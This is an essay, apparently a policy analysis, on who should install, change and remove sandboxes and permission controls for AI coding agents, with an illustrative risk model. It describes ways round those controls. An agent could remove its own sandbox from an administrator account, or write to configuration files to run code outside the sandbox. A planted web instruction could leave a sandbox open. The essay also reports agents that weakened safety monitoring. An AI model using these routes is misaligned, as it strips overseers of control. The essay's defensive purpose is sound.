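A sandbox can greatly reduce the number of permission prompts a user has to click through. Anthropic's sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% in use inside the company, according to its *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the post that announced the sandbox. Developers at other companies might see a larger or smaller reduction, depending on which tools and websites their projects need.

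The reduction also depends on using what Anthropic calls auto-allow mode, in which Claude Code runs commands inside the sandbox without asking. In regular mode, it asks about each command even when the sandbox is on. The 84% therefore measures convenience rather than how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Convenience is nevertheless a good reason to approve a setup program, because one prompt then replaces dozens. Such a setup also fits what developers say they want. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant an agent's requests in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give their agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

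People who have already turned off permission prompts have the least protection and the weakest practical reason to accept a sandbox. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A sandbox would save these people few prompts or none, and might add work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

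Anthropic has since removed most of the prompts for other users too. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in *auto mode* unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model checks Claude's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode needs no administrator rights. When Anthropic gave it the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the commands.

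Auto mode relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. A sandbox enforces its limits even when a command looks harmless, so a careful developer would want both. But Maya no longer sees many prompts, so she has less reason to ask the help desk for a sandbox.

### An illustrative model

Simple arithmetic helps show when administrator rights are worth asking for, and when a product should refuse to run without them. Risk here means the number of serious incidents per 100 users in a year. The values in this table are invented.

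| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | Risk with no control | 10 |
| rw | Risk with the weaker fallback | 4 |
| rs | Risk with the full control, leaving out flaws in its privileged component | 1 |
| s | Risk that the privileged component adds | 1 |
| d | Share of refused users who turn to an unprotected agent | Varies |

The total risk with the full control is rs + s, or 2. With the fallback it is rw, or 4. Elevation therefore reduces the total risk if rw − rs is greater than s. Here the full control prevents 3 more incidents than the fallback and its privileged component causes 1, so elevation makes users safer. If the component were so badly written that s was 4, the total would be 5, and users would be safer with the fallback.

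The component adds risk for everyone who has it installed, including people who never run the agent. Suppose only a quarter of them run it, as might happen if a company installed Cowork's service for staff who mostly use Chat. The benefit per 100 people falls from 3 incidents prevented to 0.75, while the added risk, s, stays at 1, so elevation does more harm than good. It would be worthwhile again if the company installed the service only for the people who use Cowork.

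Among 100 users who can't get the full control, there are 4 incidents if the product offers the fallback and they all use it. If the product fails closed, a share d of them turn to an unprotected agent and the rest go without an agent, which the model treats as no risk. The number of incidents is then 100 × d × r0, which is 2 if d is 20% and 6 if d is 60%. Failing closed is therefore safer than the fallback only if d is less than rw/r0, which is 40% here.

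Some people would run unprotected even if they had the fallback, perhaps because it is slow or breaks their tools. If 10% did, the fallback group would have 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 incidents, and failing closed would lead to fewer as long as d was below 46%.

The effect on all users depends on how many get approval. Suppose half do. A product that never requests administrator rights and gives everyone the weaker control has 4 incidents per 100 users. A product that requests them and falls back to the weaker control when refused averages 3 per 100, because the approved half has a rate of 2 and the refused half a rate of 4. If it fails closed instead and d is 60%, then for every 100 users the approved half contributes 1 incident and the refused half 3. The total is 4, so users as a group are no safer than if everyone had the weaker control.

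If we assume that risk falls in proportion to the dangerous commands stopped, we can estimate rw from Anthropic's experiment. Permission prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so rw would be about 8.6 with prompts as the only fallback. Failing closed would then be safer unless more than 86% of refused users ran an unprotected agent. Auto mode stopped 89%, which gives an rw of 1.1, so failing closed would be riskier once that share, d, passed 11%.

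A good fallback also weakens the case for elevation. The sandbox could use auto mode too, and if auto mode caught 89% of what got past the sandbox, rs would fall to about 0.1. The sandbox would then prevent about 1 more incident than auto mode alone, which is no more than the privileged component adds. I would not rely on these results, since attackers will look for commands that auto mode lets through, and auto mode may tend to miss the same failures as the sandbox.

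The model also leaves out the benefits of using agents. Someone who stops using an agent has no incidents but also loses the work it would have done. Because the model uses averages, a hundred separate accidents count the same as one bad update that hits a hundred computers at once, though an IT department would treat the two differently.

### The numbers that are missing

There are no published measurements of the model's five quantities. Measuring r0, rw and rs would require following similar users with different controls and counting what went wrong. The closest data come from Anthropic and cover sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk for an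 ordinary user. They also don't compare sandboxes.

The evidence on s includes known flaws, such as the one in Cowork's service, but no count of how often attackers exploit such components per computer with them installed.

The value of d matters most to a company deciding whether to fail closed, but the evidence for it is a handful of stories, such as the one from the research cluster. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts is weak evidence for d, because most of those users had probably never been refused anything. Some may also have been running Claude Code inside a container, which Anthropic provides so that the agent can work unattended. The value of d surely differs between people too, since Maya can download another agent in a minute, while Daniel may go back to his spreadsheet.

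OpenAI and Anthropic could measure part of the effect on adoption. They could record whether each user approved the setup, declined it or was blocked by a company policy, then see which mode that user worked in over the following month. They couldn't track anyone who switched to a competitor, so a survey would have to ask people whether they have administrator rights, whether a setup ever failed because they lacked them, and what they did next. Employers already have access to some of this data. Defender lists the agents on managed computers, and Administrator Protection has new event records for tracking elevations, according to Microsoft. An IT department that turned down a sandbox could check a month later which agents its staff were running.

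## Who should hold the authority to install, change and remove controls

Maya's employer can choose a sandbox for every laptop it owns, but on her own laptop she has to choose for herself. The companies that make her agent and her operating system also influence the choice, and she could let the agent decide. These five candidates differ in how well they can judge a request for administrator rights, what they gain from a weaker control, who can hold them to account and whether they can undo a mistake.

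| Candidate | Can judge the request? | Gains from a weaker control? | Accountable? | Can undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Knows what is on the computer, but rarely what a setup program does | Yes, through fewer interruptions | To the employer at work; at home, mostly bears the loss in person | Often only with help |
| The employer's IT staff | Yes, if they take the time to test it | Little, apart from fewer help desk calls | To the employer, much less to employees | Usually, on all managed computers at once |
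| The agent's vendor | Knows the control well, but not the computer | Yes, because easier setup brings in users | To customers, who can leave | By an update, if the updater still works |
| The operating system's vendor | Knows the system, but not the user's work | Somewhat, since it wants programs to keep working and may sell agents too | Weakly, because few people can switch systems | By an update that everyone has to wait for |
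| The agent | Can read the code, but a planted instruction can mislead it | Yes, it meets fewer obstacles, and so does anyone manipulating it | No | Only if it keeps rights it shouldn't have |

The agent is the weakest candidate, yet on many computers it comes close to having this authority by default.

### Why the agent's account shouldn't control the sandbox

An agent acts with its user's rights unless something limits it, and an administrator can change or remove almost any control on the computer. If Maya works as an administrator, an agent that has no sandbox, or gets out of one, may be able to remove the controls meant to restrain it. She could prevent this by running the agent from an everyday account that can't change the controls and setting them up from another account.

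Windows generally lets administrators change its security settings. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Raymond, 2026) describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could disable two Windows security features by editing the registry. Only an administrator can edit those entries, which exist so that administrators can set the policy. Raymond compares the complaint to calling a lock insecure because people can open the door from the inside.

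An agent running in Maya's administrator account still has to get her to approve a UAC prompt or find a way around it. Codex's elevated sandbox adds another obstacle by running commands under a different account. But as an administrator, Maya can remove both obstacles on her own by letting a command run outside the sandbox with administrator rights.

An agent can weaken a control without having a hostile purpose. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

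Claude Code enforces a limited form of separation. According to Anthropic, it will not start as root on Linux or macOS if the user has turned off its permission prompts.

A separate account isn't enough if the agent can still edit the control's settings. Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime that confines all of Claude Code, not just its shell commands, but warns that a session in this sandbox may still be able to write to Claude Code's configuration files. The session could use them to add a program that runs outside the sandbox the next time Maya starts Claude Code. The user has to block writes to those files separately, and should install the runtime in a folder that the session can't change.

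### A sandbox that users can tighten but not loosen

On a shared computer, an administrator can own both the rules and the code that applies them. The tool agent-sandbox, which confines coding agents on research clusters, supports this. Its *Admin Hardening Options* distinguishes *self-serve* controls, which users can bypass, from *admin-enforced* controls, which they can't. A self-serve sandbox still helps against accidents and misbehaving agents, but an agent can get around it if the user tells it to.

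In agent-sandbox's *Admin-Owned Sandbox Installation*, the administrator of a cluster, such as a university's, first uses sudo to install the scripts and a policy file in a folder owned by root. The scripts need this protection as well as the policy file, because an agent that could edit them could bypass any policy.

When Maya starts her agent, agent-sandbox reads its built-in defaults, then the administrator's policy, then her settings and finally any project settings. Her settings files are shell scripts, so they could redefine the sandbox's functions if the main program ran them. The sandbox therefore runs them in a separate process and copies out only the settings it recognizes. After each file, it compares the result with the administrator's policy and restores any protection the file removed.

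| What Maya tries to change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Block another file | The sandbox blocks it |
| Unblock a file that the administrator has blocked | The sandbox blocks it again and warns her |
| Let the agent write to another folder | The sandbox allows it, unless the administrator has ruled out that folder or one above it |
| Work on a project outside the permitted folders | The sandbox rejects the location, and refuses to start if no permitted location remains |
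| Choose a different sandbox backend | The sandbox accepts her choice |
| Change how the agent can use her home folder | Her choice at launch overrides the administrator's |

The last two rows weaken the policy considerably. Maya can choose Landlock, the weakest of the three backends. It can't stop a command from using systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, to run another command outside the sandbox. The administrator can prevent this by turning off systemd's service for individual users, a step agent-sandbox calls mandatory wherever people use Landlock.

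An administrator could also believe that a policy applies when it doesn't. If the policy file contains an error, the sandbox won't start. But if the file is missing, perhaps because someone installed the tool in a different folder, the sandbox runs with only Maya's own settings. The test program for administrators skips its checks when there is no policy file, so someone in a hurry could mistake a skipped test for a passed one.

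Whoever owns the sandbox, Maya could also bypass it by starting her agent directly. Running the agent under a separate account, as agent-sandbox's hardening guide describes, protects her files more reliably. The agent might run as maya_ai, which can't open her private keys even without a sandbox. Maya belongs to that account's group, so she can still read what the agent produces.

The separate account also lets Linux's audit log distinguish the agent's actions from Maya's. An administrator can give the account its own firewall rules too, such as one that blocks connections to the cluster's internal services.

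agent-sandbox rates the effort as high, because the administrator has to create the accounts and groups and adjust permissions on shared data. The guide describes its advice as personal analysis that no security professional has formally reviewed, so a cluster's security team should check it before using it.

### Settings that an employer controls

Employers can impose similar limits through *managed settings*, which an agent reads from a place its users can't change. For Claude Code, an organization can use its device-management system to put a settings file on each computer, or it can deliver the settings from Anthropic's servers. Codex has its own policy file for this.

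Whether employees can loosen the policy depends on how it is configured. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page from August 2026, explains that users can't override a managed rule denying Claude access to a file. But the managed rules on which files sandboxed commands may read are combined with the user's own, and a rule that allows reading overrides one that denies it. An employee could therefore let shell commands read a folder that the employer thought it had blocked. Anthropic has further settings to prevent this, but an IT department has to know that it needs them.

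The built-in sandbox is the only kind that Claude Code can enforce by itself. A team can also agree to run Claude Code in a prepared container, but Anthropic calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary" because Claude Code can also start outside one. To require the container, the employer has to block Claude Code everywhere else, through device management or a list of permitted software.

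### The case for IT staff

An employer has good reasons to give IT staff authority over the controls on its computers. IT staff can test a setup program once for everybody, and they don't have to decide while an unfinished task of their own is waiting. They can also usually remove a control from all managed computers if it causes trouble.

But delays don't hold up their own work. MSEndpointMgr's *EPM Part 1 The End of Local Admin* (2026) describes a developer who needs to install something that takes two minutes. Going through the help desk takes half an hour and may make the developer miss a deadline. The IT department can instead make the developer a local administrator, which solves the problem at once but gives up the separation.

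Intune Endpoint Privilege Management (EPM) is a middle option. Employees work in standard accounts, and IT staff decide which programs may run with administrator rights. Microsoft's *Configure Intune Endpoint Privilege Management for dev boxes* recommends setting the default answer to "Deny all requests". IT staff then write a rule for each approved program. To run one, Maya right-clicks it and selects "Run with elevated access", which gives her administrator rights for that program only.

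For less routine requests, IT staff can require a reason, which Maya types into a prompt. According to Petri's *What is Intune Endpoint Privilege Management?*, an administrator then receives the request with her name, her device and the file's name. This process suits a sandbox's setup program, which she needs only occasionally. IT staff would have to test the process first, because Codex normally starts its own setup program, and OpenAI has already fixed a bug that arose when setup ran under someone else's account.

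The rule also has to cover the programs that the approved program starts, called *child processes*. According to Microsoft's *Create elevation rules*, IT staff can deny child processes administrator rights, require each to have its own rule, or let them all run elevated. The last option ignores even rules that explicitly deny a program. Microsoft advises against broad rules for command shells and script engines because they can start anything. If Maya could elevate PowerShell under such a rule and started her agent from it, the agent and all its commands might have administrator rights.

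EPM installs its own privileged component on every managed computer, so a flaw in it could affect them all. It is a good way to approve sandboxes if an employer already uses it, but other employers should weigh this risk and the cost before installing it for a single agent. Microsoft includes EPM in its Microsoft 365 E5 business subscription.

IT staff make mistakes too, and some are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* warns that switching to role-based permissions before setting up the roles removes every user's access, and that the product has no way to undo the switch. This mistake stops work but at least doesn't expose files. IT staff could also widen someone's access without noticing, because Cowork combines the permissions from all of a person's groups. Adding Daniel to another group for an unrelated reason can expand his access but never reduce it.

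### The owner's right to refuse

On personal computers, the best argument for letting users decide is that they own the machine and the private files on it. A user who refuses a monitor mostly risks their own data, and a user who accepts a flawed one bears any loss it causes. Only the user knows how much they would mind a company reading their messages. An agent vendor may reasonably refuse to run its agent without a sandbox, but that doesn't give it a right to install one.

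A person who refuses safety controls on her own laptop can affect others, since an agent with access to her e-mail could send a client's documents to a stranger. The client may insist that she keep those documents away from the agent. That protects the client without giving anyone else authority over her laptop.

The argument for separation is harder to make for home users, because the same person runs the agent and approves changes to the computer. A separate administrator account doesn't add another person's judgment. If a manipulated agent persuades the user that it needs the sandbox turned off, the user can switch to that account and turn it off.

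However, the separation is meant to restrain the agent, not Maya. An agent in a standard account can't use most known ways around UAC. It has to ask her, and she has to enter another account's password. She may still say yes, as most of the testers did when Claude Code showed them a dangerous command. But she can refuse, which she can't do when the change happens silently.

Separation therefore seems worthwhile at home too, though it protects less than at work. Someone who often clicks through prompts could also let a relative or friend hold the administrator account. That would help Daniel more than Maya, who installs software every week and would soon ask for the password.

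### The state of Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection gives home users much of this separation without a second account to manage, because Windows creates the hidden account that runs elevated programs. Google Project Zero points out that this account has no credentials for the user to know. Somebody has to know the password for an ordinary second account, and Project Zero considers sharing it with the user a big risk.

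Microsoft now promises less about the feature than it did at first. It introduced the feature as "a new security boundary" and said it would fix any reported security bugs. It released the feature in October 2025, withdrew it, and started testing it again in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). The general rollout began with *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), and in those release notes Microsoft no longer classifies the feature as a formal security boundary. The feature still makes attacks harder, but users have less reason to expect Microsoft to treat each new way around it as a vulnerability.

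Administrator Protection in Windows 11 is off by default, and organizations can turn it on through Intune or Group Policy. Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* explains how to turn it on for one computer. In the discussion below the guide, two people reported that an update had turned it on without asking. One found it on a spouse's Windows Home computer and switched it back off, and the other asked why Microsoft was changing the setting without approval. Two posts can't show how common this was, but one does show a user undoing a security decision they hadn't agreed to.

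Others in the discussion found that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel now prompted them for administrator rights at sign-in. People who see such prompts every morning for a mouse or a graphics card could easily get used to approving them without reading.

People who use agents face a more serious difficulty. In April 2026 Microsoft advised against turning on Administrator Protection on computers that need Hyper-V or Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Cowork's virtual machine runs on Hyper-V, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox works on Windows only through WSL. If that advice still applies, Daniel has to choose between a better-protected administrator account and a virtual machine for his agent. The virtual machine would probably help him more, because it confines the code Claude runs every time he uses the agent.

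Codex's Windows sandbox needs neither feature. But with Administrator Protection on, its setup would run under the hidden account while Codex ran under Maya's. OpenAI's bug with the encrypted passwords came from the same kind of mismatch. That bug could have affected Maya even if she had approved the setup herself.

### What to leave to the vendors

The operating system's vendor already has authority over the whole computer, so relying on it doesn't require trusting another company. It can also apply one set of rules to every agent. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes a plan for Windows to run only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and IT staff could still make exceptions for particular apps. Windows would also ask users before an app opened private files or installed other software, and they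 could change their answers later.

Being able to change the answer would be an improvement, because revoking access in a settings page is much easier than searching the disk for permission entries that a sandbox left behind. But a signature that identifies a program's maker doesn't show that the program is safe.

Windows may also become able to tell an agent from its user. The August update included a preview feature that lets approved components attach an identifier to an agent's process. Windows protects the identifier and passes it to every program the agent starts. So far Microsoft has described using it when an agent signs in to a service. If Windows also showed it in elevation prompts, Maya would know that her agent had made the request, and an employer could refuse all such requests.

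One drawback of Microsoft's authority is that the company would be judging agents and security products that compete with its own. People who dislike its decisions can't easily move to another system. Microsoft should therefore let owners overrule its defaults, as the February plan does.

The agent's vendor understands its own control best and often learns of flaws first. A single fix from OpenAI or Anthropic can protect customers who have never heard of the flaw. These are good reasons to let the vendor design and repair the control. They are weaker reasons to let it decide how much access the control gets, because a vendor wants people to start using its agent quickly and each extra setup step loses some of them.

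Cowork divides the authority sensibly for organizations. Anthropic supplies the virtual machine, while the customer's administrators decide which websites it can reach, which folders employees can connect and which extensions they can install. Employees can choose what to work on within those limits.

A vendor could learn what its customers' computers allow without taking control of them. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, reports that Microsoft has begun previewing a single measure of whether a computer's basic protections are on, which the computer's hardware can confirm. An employer might accept this as evidence that Maya's own laptop has those protections on and stop demanding to manage it, though the measure doesn't cover what her agent does.

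### Asking an agent to install its own sandbox

Coding agents routinely install software, so Maya might tell hers to set up its own sandbox. There is a fair case for this, because the agent can read the documentation faster than she can, check her Linux version and write a policy that fits her project. That policy would probably be better than one she copied from a forum, and without the agent's help she might never set up a sandbox.

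An agent installing its own safety controls would need the administrator rights that those controls should deny it. It would also be reading web pages for instructions while it held those rights, and a sentence planted in one of them could lead it to leave a folder open or create an extra account. A mistake by the agent could do the same damage. Asking it to test the result wouldn't help much, because it might repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

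Maya can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent prepare the setup and running it herself:

1. The agent works with ordinary rights. It writes the policy and a setup script, and lists each account, file and firewall rule that the script would change.
2. Maya ends the session and copies the script to a folder that the agent's account can't write to. Otherwise a process left behind by the agent could change the script after she had read it.
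3. She reads the copy, or asks someone who understands it to do so, and runs it from an administrator account. If the vendor provides a signed installer, she should use that for the privileged part and have the agent write only the policy.
4. The script leaves the policy and the sandbox's code in folders that belong to the administrator.
5. She starts a new session inside the sandbox and tries some forbidden actions, such as reading a dummy file outside the project.

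This takes perhaps 15 minutes and requires someone who can read the script. If nobody can, Maya would do better with a sandbox built into the operating system.

Agents can safely have some authority over their own limits if they can only tighten them, as with Landlock's restrictions. A manipulated agent could then at worst use this authority to make itself less useful. An agent could cut off its own network access before opening a suspicious file. Restoring access should require a decision from outside the sandbox.

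### Updates and removal

Whoever approves a control also has to decide how far to trust its later versions. EPM makes this choice explicit. According to Microsoft's *Configure elevation policies and rules*, an EPM rule can identify a program by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, or by the certificate its maker signed it with.

If IT staff use the hash, they have to approve every new version, because the rule stops matching when the vendor changes anything in the file. If they use the certificate, new versions keep working, but the rule may also cover versions that request much more access than the first one did. They can narrow the rule by adding the file's name and path, and set a minimum version to keep employees from installing an old release with a known flaw.

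The certificate is probably the better choice for a control that needs frequent repairs, because delaying a repair leaves every computer exposed. The vendor should then ask for a new approval whenever an update needs more rights than before, for example to add a background service, because approval for security fixes shouldn't also cover an expansion of the product.

Updates can also conflict with users' changes. When agent-sandbox upgrades, it replaces unedited settings files, keeps the ones users have edited, and shows a message about the new version. This respects users' choices, but someone who ignores the message may keep an outdated setting. The administrator's rules still apply, which is another reason to put important settings in them.

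A control can interfere with other programs' updates. If Administrator Protection blocks one, Microsoft suggests turning the feature off temporarily, which requires a restart. Someone who forgets to turn it back on loses the protection without having decided to give it up.

The agent should never be able to remove the control placed on it. On a work laptop, IT staff should decide whether to remove the control, since an employee in a hurry has the most to gain from removing it. On a personal computer, the owner should always be able to remove the control completely, including any accounts, services and permissions it added. A vendor that can't offer this shouldn't ask home users for administrator rights.

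Employers also need a way to remove a control that stops the computer from starting, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. EPM can't help because it only works once Windows is running, and an employee with a standard account can't make the repair alone. IT staff could keep an emergency administrator password for each laptop, read it out over the phone, and change it as soon as the laptop works again.
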